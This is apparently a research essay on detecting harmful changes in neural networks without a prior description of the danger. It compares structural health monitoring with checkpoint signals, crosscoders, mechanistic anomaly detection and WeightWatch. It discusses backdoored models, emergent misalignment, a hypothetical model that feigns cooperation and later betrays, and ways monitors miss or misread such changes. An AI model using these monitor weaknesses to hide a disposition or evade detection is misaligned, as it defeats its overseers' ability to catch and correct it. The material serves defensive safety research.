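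A list of named faults does not necessarily show which ones matter. Nikiforov's main example is satellite navigation, where monitoring is meant to catch a fault when it causes an unacceptable error in the calculated position. He writes that other faults are of no importance and that a user may regard their detection as a false alarm. The aircraft's needs determine the acceptable position error, which is a standard of harm.

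The size of a monitor's signal doesn't always match the amount of harm. Suppose three sensors measure a vehicle's position along a line, the system averages their readings, and the monitor looks for disagreement among them. If one sensor reads 3 metres too high, the sensors disagree and the average is off by 1 metre. If one reads 3 metres too high and another 3 metres too low, they disagree even more, but the average is correct. If all three read 1 metre too high, the average is again off by 1 metre, but the sensors agree, so the monitor detects nothing.

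### Damage to bridges and aircraft

Structural health monitoring is the closest engineering parallel to looking for dangerous structure in a network. Engineers attach sensors to a bridge, aircraft or oil platform and use the readings to look for damage. Worden and Manson (2007), in *The application of machine learning to structural health monitoring*, describe density-based novelty detection, a common approach that uses the undamaged structure as the reference. They divide the work into four levels: detecting damage, locating it, assessing its extent, and predicting how safe the structure is or how long it will last.

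In the same year, Worden, Farrar and two colleagues proposed seven "fundamental axioms" for the field. The third axiom, in the list that UC San Diego publishes, is that unsupervised learning can identify the existence and location of damage, but that identifying its type and severity "generally" requires supervised learning. An unsupervised detector needs readings only from the healthy structure. A classifier would ordinarily need labelled examples of both fatigue cracks and loose bolts to distinguish them.

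*The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring* (Farrar, Dervilis and Worden, 2025) shares two authors with the axioms but seems to differ from them on location. It also says that detection needs only normal data, but it gives location as an example of a task that needs a supervised classifier and labelled damage data. *Topics in Modal Analysis & Testing, Volume 8* likewise describes a study of a Gnat trainer aircraft's wing that treated location as supervised, with data collected for every damage case. Whether location needs labelled data probably depends on the sensors. A crack affects strain mainly nearby, so a change in strain at one sensor suggests where the damage is. A change in the way a whole wing vibrates doesn't show this unless someone has learned the pattern for each location.

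A diagnosis can also come from a detailed model of the system, without labelled examples. Farrar and colleagues describe a test in which engineers cut into a girder of a highway bridge to imitate a fatigue crack. Before and after the cut, they adjusted a computer model of the bridge until it reproduced the measured vibrations. By comparing the stiffness of the two models, they could show that there was damage, where it was and how extensive it was, without examples of other damaged bridges. The method relied on a detailed model of the bridge and the knowledge that a crack reduces stiffness, and nobody has a comparable model of a trained network.

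Even the unsupervised part of the work relies on knowledge of damage. Sensors record vibration or strain, and engineers must decide which features to monitor. Worden, Dervilis and Farrar complain in *Applying the Concept of Complexity to Structural Health Monitoring* (2019) that engineers make nearly all such choices ad hoc, often from judgement and experience alone. For example, even when a detector is trained without labelled cracks, engineers have it monitor resonance frequencies because they know that cracks tend to lower them.

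### Dixit's objection and the Mars drill

In the 2024 preprint *Discussion about the Axioms of Structural Health Monitoring*, Dixit argues that the field should drop the axiom about supervised learning. He writes that an axiom has to hold in every case, so it can't contain the word "generally". He accepts that the statement describes the current state of the art, but he expects unsupervised methods to improve. He says that a NASA prototype of a Mars drill has already diagnosed its own faults and recovered from them "in an unsupervised learning mode".

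The drill's documentation doesn't support that description. *DAME* (Glass, Cannon and colleagues) lists six major faults, each with a definition and a recovery procedure, drawn from theory and field observations. One is corkscrewing, in which the drill catches on protruding material and starts to screw itself into the ground. The software recognises this by a strong pull on the drill string and responds by stopping and reversing the drill. The team derived such rules by watching faults in the laboratory and during two earlier field seasons. A separate part of the system used a neural network to classify vibrations, which the team trained on observed and simulated data for various faults, according to *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis System for NASA Mars Subsurface Drill Prototype* (Balaban, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2007).

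Dixit appears to have confused unsupervised operation with unsupervised learning. In tests at an Arctic crater in 2006, the drill worked for 44 hours without human control, but it relied on a list of faults that people had compiled beforehand. All six faults occurred during the tests, and the software correctly identified five. The sixth occurs when cuttings choke the drill. The software routinely misidentified it, a false isolation in Nikiforov's terms, because there was too little torque to distinguish it from a jammed bit.

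Another part of the software followed the axiom's division quite closely. It compared the sensor readings with predictions from a model of normal drilling and, when the two differed, searched a set of known faults for the best explanation. The drill is therefore better evidence for the axiom than against it.

Dixit's complaint about the word "generally" is fair, though, and the bridge test shows that labelled damage isn't always necessary. Unsupervised methods can also help with diagnosis. For example, a clustering algorithm could group similar alarms, so that an engineer who inspects one jammed bit learns what the whole group means. This saves a lot of labour, but the engineer still has to make that inspection to name the group.

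Dixit also disputes the axiom that assessing damage requires comparing two states of a system. He points out that a shopper can reject a bad tomato without having seen it in better condition, and that it may never have been in better condition. The shopper judges it against a set of desired characteristics, which Dixit distinguishes from a baseline state. The distinction is useful for neural networks because someone with a standard for acceptable models could find a harmful skill by testing a single checkpoint, even if the skill dates from pretraining.

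Dixit replaces that axiom with one stating that the assessment of damage depends on how people define the system's performance. He writes that a minor crack may not count as damage in a bridge beam but may be a serious fault in a nuclear power plant. So although he denies that diagnosis always needs supervised learning, he agrees that it needs a standard of acceptable performance. This is close to the weak thesis, which says that somebody must have a standard of harm, though not labelled examples or a list of faults, by the time they judge a change dangerous.

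### Stable structures and developing networks

CUSUM could help detect slow changes in a training run. In the constructed case of a slowly strengthening tendency to conceal mistakes, neighbouring checkpoints differed too little to show anything unusual. If the signal had been steady beforehand, the chart designed for a jump to 1 would raise an alarm after about 16 of the 300 checkpoints. But harmless learning at the same rate would trigger the alarm just as early.

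Engineers want a bridge's structure to stay as it is, but some harmless variation remains. Farrar and colleagues show that the main bending shape of an undamaged bridge differs visibly between 10:00 in the morning and 5:30 in the afternoon, because the sun heats one side in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Engineers can account for this variation by collecting readings over a long period, since the heating pattern repeats each day. Training has no such cycle, and a network that has learned long division doesn't normally return to its earlier state.

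A monitor for a developing system has to compare it with an expected course of development. Paediatricians do this with growth charts. They expect a child to get taller each year, and they investigate if the child falls well below the usual curve. A team could likewise predict how a measurement should move during training and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors. But CUSUM adds up small errors whatever their cause. If the prediction is consistently 0.6 units too low, the CUSUM chart designed for a jump to 1 will raise an alarm after about 40 steps of ordinary training.

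Training conditions also differ from those in the worked example. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of what they have learned, so their prediction errors are unlikely to be independent, and the calculated false-alarm rates may be badly wrong. *E-detectors* describes a method that does not require independence, but the user must still set a limit on normal behaviour that remains valid throughout the run. There may also be too few readings. Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight checkpoints in each fine-tuning run, so a chart that needs 14 readings would have finished too late. A team would have to measure the network more often, perhaps at every training step.

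Locating a change is easier in a network than in a bridge, because anyone who has the weights can measure every component at every checkpoint, while engineers can fit only a limited number of sensors to a bridge. If a measurement jumps in one layer and stays flat in the others, the team knows where to start looking. It may still have to trace effects across the network, because the layer that changed most may not contain the whole mechanism.

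The biggest difference between monitoring a bridge and monitoring a model in training is what people can infer from an alarm. A bridge in use rarely becomes stronger by itself, so once engineers have ruled out weather and traffic, they have good reason to suspect that a lasting change is damage. This assumption largely replaces an advance description of the danger, so an unsupervised alarm on a bridge is already close to a judgement that something is wrong. In training, most large changes are supposed to be improvements, so people can infer almost nothing from the same alarm about whether a change is harmful.

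Worden, Dervilis and Farrar propose that damage increases a system's complexity, another principle that doesn't transfer to neural networks. They measure complexity by entropy and give a simple proof that damage raises it. But a network can also become more complex when it learns a useful skill, so a detector based on this principle might respond most strongly when training is going well.

Labelled examples of damage are scarce in engineering. Farrar and colleagues call it financially inconceivable to damage copies of an aircraft in many ways just to train a classifier. They prefer to borrow labels from similar structures, and they report successful transfers between two real bridges and between the wings of two aircraft models. They warn that borrowed labels can make the diagnosis worse if the structures differ too much.

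AI researchers have an advantage because they can easily copy a network. They can fine-tune a copy on insecure code or plant a backdoor in it, record how its measurements change, and add the result to a list of known faults. They can't do this for a danger that nobody has thought of, and a deliberately planted fault may look different from one that develops by itself, as Anthropic warned about its sleeper agents. Farrar and colleagues still list defining the damage to look for as an open problem in their field, one they consider especially hard for new systems with no maintenance history.

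## What signals from training checkpoints have found, and what named the findings

An alarm during training does not show whether a change is harmful, so someone has to find out what the change does. Several teams have tracked unsupervised signals through real training runs and then worked out what had changed, mostly by measuring structures or behaviours they already expected. Some also wrote descriptions only after looking at the evidence.

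### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how freely a network's weights can vary without raising the loss. Suppose the weights *w*₀ sit at a low point of the loss, and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup>, and the exponent λ is the coefficient. (The exact formula also has a logarithmic factor.)

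Consider a toy network with two weights, *u* and *v*, that each lie between −1 and 1. If the loss is *u*² + *v*², the settings with a loss of at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is *u*² and *v* has no effect, they form a strip of area 4√ε, so λ is 0.5. If the loss is *u*⁴, the strip has area 4ε<sup>1/4</sup>, so λ is 0.25. A low λ means that many settings work about equally well, so the network is simple in the sense that its weights need little precision.

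Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use an estimator that Lau and colleagues had introduced. A program starts at a checkpoint and wanders among nearby weight settings in small, noisy steps. It aims to visit each setting *w* with a probability proportional to exp(−*n*β*L*(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*₀‖²). Here *L* is the loss on *n* examples, β controls how strongly the program favours low loss, and γ controls how tightly it stays near the checkpoint. The estimate is

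λ̂ = *n*β(average of *L*(*w*) over the visited settings − *L*(*w*₀)).

If *n*β is 1,000 in the toy network and the pull towards *w*₀ is negligible, the average loss exceeds the minimum by 0.001 for *u*² + *v*², by 0.0005 for *u*² and by 0.00025 for *u*⁴. Multiplying each excess by 1,000 recovers the three coefficients.

The theory defines the coefficient only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still applied the estimator throughout training. Their estimates were stable when the pull was strong enough, and earlier work had also found the estimator reliable on small networks. The calculation uses the training data and the loss, but no information about harm.

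### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and a smaller transformer that had to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They plotted the coefficient over training and placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, which gave five stages for each model. Then they looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure that coincided with the stages. The table gives their findings for the language model, where a token is a word or part of a word.

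| Stage | Training steps | Measures that changed | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Match between predictions and the frequencies of token pairs | To predict the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Loss on common short sequences; loss after removing position information | Common phrases and the use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Attention to the previous token | The first part of the induction circuit |
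| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Attention to the token that followed an earlier match; benefit from earlier text | Induction heads |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | None found | Unknown |

The measures for LM3 and LM4 were descriptions prepared beforehand. Hoogland and colleagues chose this kind of model because earlier researchers had already found induction heads in it and worked out how they operate. They used the coefficient to find where LM4 began and ended, and the known circuit to interpret what happened during it. They also found the boundaries of LM5, but none of their measures changed during that stage, so it remains unexplained. Even in LM3, where they recognised the circuit, they could not explain why the coefficient fell, which would mean that the model was becoming simpler while it built something new.

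Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the regression model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at learning from unusually large ones. Someone watching only the ordinary test loss would have missed this. The coefficient fell over the same period, so it could have prompted a closer look, but the researchers had to test the model on large inputs to learn that it had become fragile. They also found that many weights in the model's final normalisation layer had gone to zero, and conjecture that this explains part of the coefficient's fall. This explanation looks more like a description written after detection than a match with a known circuit.

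Similar stages appeared when the team repeated training from different random starts. In the regression model, statistics based on curvature, a more common way to study the loss, did not reveal the clear boundaries that the coefficient did. One reason may be that curvature can't distinguish a weight with no effect from one with a very flat effect. In the toy network, *u*² and *u*² + *v*⁴ have the same curvature at the minimum, but the coefficient is 0.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

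Hoogland and colleagues describe the coefficient as an "unsupervised" alternative to measures that require understanding the mechanism in advance. They add that someone still has to interpret any change it reveals. Their results support both statements, though only for small models in which researchers knew roughly what to expect.

### When emergent misalignment appears

Emergent misalignment is a test case in which the learned change is plainly harmful. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) studied when it develops during training. The researchers kept a model's original weights fixed and trained only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, which in its simplest form can push the model's activations along just one direction. They reported that the direction responsible for misalignment forms within a narrow window of training, with a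 peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Emergent Mirage* how to measure the turn in the adapter. At each step, the method draws two arrows from the adapter's current position, one to its position five steps earlier and one to its position five steps later. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them. If the adapter is moving in a straight line, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. A spike therefore marks a sharp change of direction, whatever the adapter is turning towards.

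Turner's team used an existing test to learn that the change of course led to misalignment. Like the 72-question evaluation described earlier, the test had a second language model score the answers, with very similar instructions and cutoffs. Betley had discovered and described the danger before anyone looked for its onset in the weights.

In their 2025 paper *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch found that the gradient norm peaks well before the model's behaviour changes. They used a statistical distance between the model's answers at different points in training to find when the answers changed most, though this did not show how they changed. They also described qualities such as alignment and verbosity in plain English and asked a language model to judge the answers by them, which let them estimate how much of the overall change each quality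 accounted for.

The gradient peak alone would have shown only that the data were pushing strongly on the weights. The statistical distance would also have shown that the model's answers were changing, and someone could then have read them. But Arnold and Lörch needed a measure of alignment to say that the peak preceded misalignment. A team without one could still have started reading the answers when it saw the peak, which is probably the most useful response to such an early signal.

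Experiments by Rao and colleagues show that the gradient norm reveals little about what kind of change is happening in a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The gradient norm spiked at about step 700, when they switched to safe data and began to repair the model, and at about step 1,400, when they switched back and began to damage it again. This is a real example of the case in premise 3, where a harmless and a dangerous change produce much the same signal.

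The average gradient norm was lower on the safe data, so a more detailed reading might have distinguished the phases. But only people who knew which advice was safe could tell that the lower norm was the good one. The safe answers in the original dataset were also much longer, which could have affected the norm.

Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce the link that Turner's team reported. In the first risky phase the adapter changed direction sharply at about step 200, but they saw no matching jump in misaligned answers, and the later phases had no comparable spike. They conclude that neither the adapter's turns nor the gradient norm reliably coincides with behavioural change. However, they appear to compare the turn in a run with the simplest adapter with misalignment scores from a run with a larger one, which weakens their evidence. The result is a good reason to doubt that the signal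 works in general, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding.

Another description of danger prepared in advance, the standard benchmark StrongREJECT, tests whether models comply with harmful requests. It showed no strong sign of misalignment in models that gave harmful answers to benign questions. A prepared description is of limited help if it describes a different danger.

### Following features across checkpoints

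Researchers can use a single curve to decide when to look, but a list of features also gives them something to inspect. Separate sparse autoencoders trained on each checkpoint produce lists that can't be directly matched, so a crosscoder learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints. For each feature, it also learns one vector per checkpoint that translates the feature back into that checkpoint's activations. If the vector has length 0.2 in an early checkpoint and 1.8 in a later one, the later checkpoint accounts for 90% of the combined length (1.8/2.0), which suggests that the feature is mostly new. Researchers can make this comparison without choosing a task or defining harm.

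In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to track how three language models with about a billion weights each learned grammar during training. To choose checkpoints, they plotted each model's accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects and the similarity of its middle-layer activations between checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, both changed markedly between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, with accuracy rising from about 50% (chance) to over 90%. They then trained a crosscoder on the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

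The crosscoder had 16,384 features, and comparing the lengths of their vectors did not show which ones mattered for grammar. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated how much removing each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. They kept the ten most influential features at each checkpoint and read the passages that activated them most strongly. One feature had 2% of its total effect at the first of the three checkpoints, 68% at the second and 30% at the third. After reading passages such as "Most older scientists said", they described it as a detector of plural nouns for people.

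Nobody had to predict that detector, because the team found the feature first, then read the evidence and wrote the description. Premise 6 rules out this order. But the team had used the grammar test to choose which features to read about. A feature for concealing mistakes would probably have had too little effect on verbs to reach the top ten. A team could drop the test and rank features by how much their vectors changed, but it would then have to read about many that turn out to be trivial.

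The labels also have limits, because the passages that activate a feature show what it responds to but may not reveal everything it does. Labels can be imprecise even as descriptions of inputs. For example, one detector of the word "man" also responds to the first part of "manned aircraft".

Researchers can use the same approach to study what a network loses. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow each feature's vector as a network learns a series of tasks. In principle, this could reveal that fine-tuning is weakening a feature that a safeguard depends on, but someone would first have to know that the safeguard depends on it.

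### Losses that begin to move together

In the preprint *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer try to give early warning of transitions. They build on the idea that a new ability helps with many examples at once, so while a network is starting to acquire it, the losses on those examples should rise and fall together, even before they fall overall.

The post *early warning signals for capabilities during training* explains the version of the method that needs the least compute. Researchers record the loss on each of a fixed set of examples at regular intervals, then compute the covariance matrix of these losses over a sliding window of training steps. Each eigenvalue of the matrix gives the strength of one independent pattern in how the losses vary together. The warning signal, called the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of these eigenvalues.

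If four examples have losses that vary independently, each with variance 1, all four eigenvalues are 1 and the variance of the eigenvalues is zero. If every pair of losses instead has a correlation of 0.9, one eigenvalue rises to 3.7, the other three fall to 0.1, and the variance of the eigenvalues rises to about 2.4. The participation ratio, a second measure that gives roughly the number of patterns in the losses, falls from 4 to about 1.2.

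Hennick and Corlouer prove that the signal warns of transitions in which the surrounding loss landscape flattens beforehand. As it flattens, the network recovers more slowly from random disturbances and its fluctuations grow. There is no such warning when a network jumps between two valleys that both stay steep, although the post argues that some jumps begin with a small local change that a monitor could catch.

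They tested the signal on simple linear networks, the formation of induction heads, emergent misalignment and grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. The post reports that the signal worked in basically all these settings without tuning. However, almost all the transitions they chose were already known. The researchers located each one directly, checked where the signal had spiked in relation to it, and used the known transition to interpret the spike.

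The method offers some help with naming an unknown change. The leading eigenvectors show which examples are moving together, so a person could read those examples and guess what they have in common. This works only if the examples cover the new ability. The post's author acknowledges this problem, asking how anyone can tell that behaviour has changed without being able to observe it. A reader who wanted to detect scheming suggested examples about blackmail and awareness of being tested, but asked how to know that these would catch every related skill. Choosing such examples still requires a description of the danger, though a looser one than a scoring rule.

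### What a known precursor adds

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes in detail one grokking run repeated with five random starts. A one-layer transformer memorised its training data within about 200 steps. A measure called spectral entropy then fell over most of the remaining time before the network could handle new examples. The researchers interpreted this fall using a second measure, which tracks how closely the network's internal representation matches the Fourier method of modular arithmetic. They could build that measure because others had already worked out the method.

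Hennick and Corlouer's timing results look promising, but a signal that moves before an event in every successful run may also move in runs where the event never happens. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, points out that they report no false-alarm rate, no warning time measured at a fixed false-alarm rate, and no comparison with simpler signals. In his own experiments, a spectral signal that used no labels appeared to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but in a confirmation test he had specified beforehand, it raised false alarms on new runs that had learned the wrong structure. The signal had largely been detecting his changes to the training procedure.

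Howe had much more success with a known circuit. An induction head needs the output of a head that attends to the previous token, so the previous-token head usually forms first. He trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random starts, and used the step at which each one's previous-token score reached 0.10 to predict when it would begin to copy repeated sequences. The rank correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.977, and the median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time until copying appeared. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

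He also trained networks that could not form induction heads, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and none of them set off the alarm. Then he designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and the alarm went off in all 10 networks that could not learn to copy. Requiring early signs of copying as well as the previous-token score removed the false alarms. A good description of the circuit was not enough to prevent them until he had worked out what else could produce its first component.

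This single-author preprint studies small models and a harmless ability, but it is the most informative test of false alarms among these studies because it includes runs in which the ability never appears. It also depends the most on prior knowledge. Nobody knows the precursor of a disposition to deceive, or whether one exists, so there is no obvious way to apply the successful half of the method to an unforeseen danger.

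### Gradual, small and artefactual transitions

Some changes during training never produce a transition in the metric being tracked. In OLMo-1B, one of the models that Bayazit and colleagues studied, grammatical accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. A detector based on jumps in accuracy would miss these later changes, while one based on any change in the activations would flag the whole period without identifying a particular moment to investigate.

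The choice of score can also make a gradual change look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model's alignment scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their average starts at 90 and falls by 10 points every 50 steps. If only scores below 30 count as misaligned, the misalignment rate rises from about 2% at step 200 to 84% at step 350, even though the average falls at a constant pace. Some jumps still appear when the score is changed. When researchers saw grammatical structure form abruptly in BERT, an earlier language model, they replaced accuracy with continuous measures and still found a clear break.

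Small transitions are easy to miss in the average loss. If a new skill affects one token in a thousand and reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.004. Bayazit and colleagues mention a method, POLCA, that looks for hidden transitions in the losses of similar examples, where the same drop would be much larger. The local learning coefficient of a whole network has a similar limitation. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of learning from context, to appear as separate stages. In their language model, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to connect during stage LM2, before the team could measure any resulting change in outputs or attention patterns.

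Larger models may make both problems worse. Hoogland and colleagues expect them to change more gradually, and a harmful disposition might involve a smaller fraction of the network than induction heads do in a two-layer model. Computing the coefficient for one component or one kind of data at a time makes small changes easier to see, but researchers then have to choose the components and data, or search many combinations and accept more false alarms.

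Training settings can also create or move a transition. A sudden change in the size of the training steps can squeeze gradual learning into a short period. Researchers studying BERT checked for this by plotting its progress against the distance its weights travelled instead of the number of steps, and the jump remained. Howe found that halving the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, lengthened the gap between the previous-token head and copying by a factor of 2.27. Halving the number of examples per step lengthened it by a factor of 2.35. A monitor calibrated for a transition at a fixed number of steps could therefore raise an alarm just because someone changed the settings.

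The data can mislead in the same way. Rao and colleagues at first thought that a few dozen examples of safe advice had realigned their model and that risky advice could no longer misalign it. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, returning to risky advice misaligned the model again. Their alignment test showed an improvement during the original repair, and a detector might have correctly shown a large change, but neither would have shown that much of the effect came from the length of the answers.

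## Detectors for language models that start without a description of the behaviour

In most of the checkpoint studies, researchers started with a structure or behaviour they already knew how to measure. An auditor who receives a finished language model may not know what to measure, because a hidden behaviour could be almost anything. Several teams have built detectors that work without examples of the bad behaviour, but each needs something else, such as an earlier version of the model, a set of trusted answers or a large stock of prompts.

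### Ordinary outputs with unusual causes

The most ambitious proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, aims to flag outputs that a model produced for an unusual reason, even if they look normal. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, described it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it knows.

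In Christiano's example, an AI system predicts the pictures several cameras will take of a diamond in a vault. It usually predicts pictures of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. But it could predict the same pictures because a thief will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. Someone who sees only the predicted pictures can't tell these cases apart.

The method starts with a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears safe and is safe. Researchers then look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts matching views from every camera and a diamond that stays the same from one moment to the next. When a new input leads to the same prediction, they check whether the explanation still applies. Normally the image is steady because light keeps reflecting off the same arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica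 between two frames, the image is steady because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal explanation fails.

More generally, let *f*(*x*) be a number computed from the model's output on input *x*, such as how clearly the predicted pictures show a diamond. On the trusted set, *f*(*x*) varies around some average. For a new input, the detector estimates how much of the difference between *f*(*x*) and that average comes from the causes that normally make *f* vary. Ordinary novelty scores flag unusual inputs, but this method would pass an unusual input that the model handled in the usual way. Nobody has to understand the explanation, because a program could record which parts of the network account for the trusted predictions and flag any input whose prediction depends on other parts.

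No such program exists yet for large models. Christiano wrote that ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and that finding explanations might be impossible. He suggested backdoors as a test problem. He expected that recognising an input containing the trigger as an attack would be "radically easier" than determining from the model alone whether it has a backdoor.

Even with a good definition, the method would have trouble with cases that are new but harmless. Suppose a thief brings a new kind of drill, and the AI stops the theft in a way that never occurred in the trusted set. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a somewhat new reason. A strict standard for what counts as the normal reason would flag this success, but loosening the standard might cause the method to miss some tampering.

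One possible remedy is to work out what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only half of its plan. If the plan was honest, the thief might escape with the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. If the plan was to tamper with the cameras, one might show the diamond while another showed an empty stand. This remedy fails if the thief attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, because half a defence also leaves the cameras in disagreement. It also relies on a description of the danger, since it looks for particular signs of tampering.

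A model that only pretends to be cooperative is an even harder case. Christiano hoped that its good behaviour in training and its later betrayal would involve different mechanisms. In training, its answers would vary with its beliefs while its decision to be honest stayed the same, and that decision would change at the betrayal. But one could equally say that the model had the same reason for both, which was to gain power. The detector would raise an alarm only if it distinguished reasons finely enough, and the trusted set doesn't determine how finely it does so.

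### Tests on "quirky" models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a simpler version that uses statistics of a model's internals instead of explanations. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule, which sometimes still gave the right answer, when it named Bob. The detector had to recognise when a model was following the faulty rule, without having seen an example of it.

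In an earlier version of this task, a detector could succeed just by noticing the name. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, reported an average AUROC of 95% on that version. To make the task harder, Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each character. They gave the detectors easy questions with four of the Alice-like names as trusted data, and tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind.

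Scoring activations by their Mahalanobis distance from the trusted data gave an average AUROC of 82% for Mistral and 74% for Llama. Some detectors also received the unlabelled test data, which mixed both kinds of answer. The best of these reached 94% and 79%, as expected from Blanchard and colleagues' reasoning about mixed samples. EleutherAI points out that the mixture may be especially helpful here because Bob has only one unusual way of answering. If every anomaly were different, a mixed sample would contain too few examples of each kind to help much.

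These averages combine very different results for different tasks, and no detector worked on every task and model. Across all the detectors, the mean AUROC for multiplication was 89% for Mistral and 92% for Llama. For sentiment it was 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing. For city populations it was 91% for Mistral but 49% for Llama, although both models had learned to answer differently for Bob. The population test was unusually hard because the correct answers to the easy questions were nearly all "true" and those to the hard questions nearly all "false", so normal answers in the test looked unfamiliar too.

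The team also tried a probe modelled on Anthropic's generic probes for sleeper agents. They trained it to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and it reached only 64% on Mistral. A generic description that works for one planted behaviour can therefore fail for another.

The detectors responded to Bob's method of answering rather than to his mistakes. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer (83%) than on those where they differed (79%). An auditor who checked a flagged answer would often find it correct, and would have to examine many more answers to learn that the method behind them was unreliable. The auditor would also need a trusted set to start with, which in this experiment came from people who knew which answers were Alice's.

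### WeightWatch

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and its base model can calculate how fine-tuning changed the weights. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use this difference to choose which activations to monitor. Their method, WeightWatch, requires no fine-tuning data.

Let *W* be a table of weights that turns a layer's input into its output, and let Δ*W* be the fine-tuned table minus the original. A standard technique called singular value decomposition writes the difference as a sum,

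Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

with the largest σ first. When the input points along *v*₁, fine-tuning has added an extra σ₁ units of output along *u*₁. The first few *u* directions are thus the ones in which fine-tuning can change the output most. WeightWatch takes the top 20 directions from each of two tables in every layer, or 40 directions per layer.

WeightWatch then processes ordinary conversations and measures, for each token, the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It records the lowest and highest values so far for every direction. If a new input falls outside any of these ranges, WeightWatch flags it and widens the range. Suppose similarity to one direction has stayed between −0.10 and 0.15, and a prompt with a backdoor trigger produces 0.40. WeightWatch flags the prompt and extends the range to 0.40. A second use of the same trigger may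 then pass unnoticed, so somebody has to investigate the first alarm.

Suppose the monitor has seen *n* − 1 harmless inputs and another arrives from the same source. Each of the *n* inputs is equally likely to have the highest similarity to a given direction, so the new one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a record high and the same chance of setting a record low. With *t* directions, the probability that it sets at least one record and causes a false alarm is at most 2*t*/*n*. Zhong and Raghunathan's version of this bound includes a much smaller correction.

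A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions. To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 1%, 2 × 1,280/*n* must be at most 0.01, so *n* must be at least 256,000. The true rate may be lower than the bound, because the bound counts an input once for every record it sets, and an unusual conversation may set many at once. The guarantee holds only if later conversations resemble the earlier ones, so it no longer applies if, for example, users suddenly start writing in another language.

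Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine kinds of backdoored model, which comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. It flagged 93% to 100% of backdoor uses in eight of them and 67% in the ninth, although the paper's summary gives the higher range for all nine. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, and they got a much better result with other words. False-positive rates were below 1% throughout.

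These are impressive results on the easier of Christiano's two problems, since the trigger was present in the inputs being monitored. Zhong and Raghunathan also show why activations alone may not be enough. In one poisoned model, the main directions of variation in the activations separated prompts with the trigger from those without it when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. A direction taken from the weight difference separated the two groups cleanly. An auditor would not have known which direction to choose, but WeightWatch monitors all of them, so the auditor doesn't have to.

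The results were more mixed for models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a subject. WeightWatch flagged 95% of the relevant conversations for a model trained to suppress harmful content, 91% for one trained to forget Harry Potter, and 36% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Before setting the normal ranges, the researchers removed conversations about the unlearned subject, which required knowing what it was.

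The researchers came closer to the harder problem in an open-ended audit of three public models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest. GPT-5.1 summarised, in at most ten words, what these had in common. The researchers then read some of the summaries, used another model to pick out interesting ones, and counted keywords.

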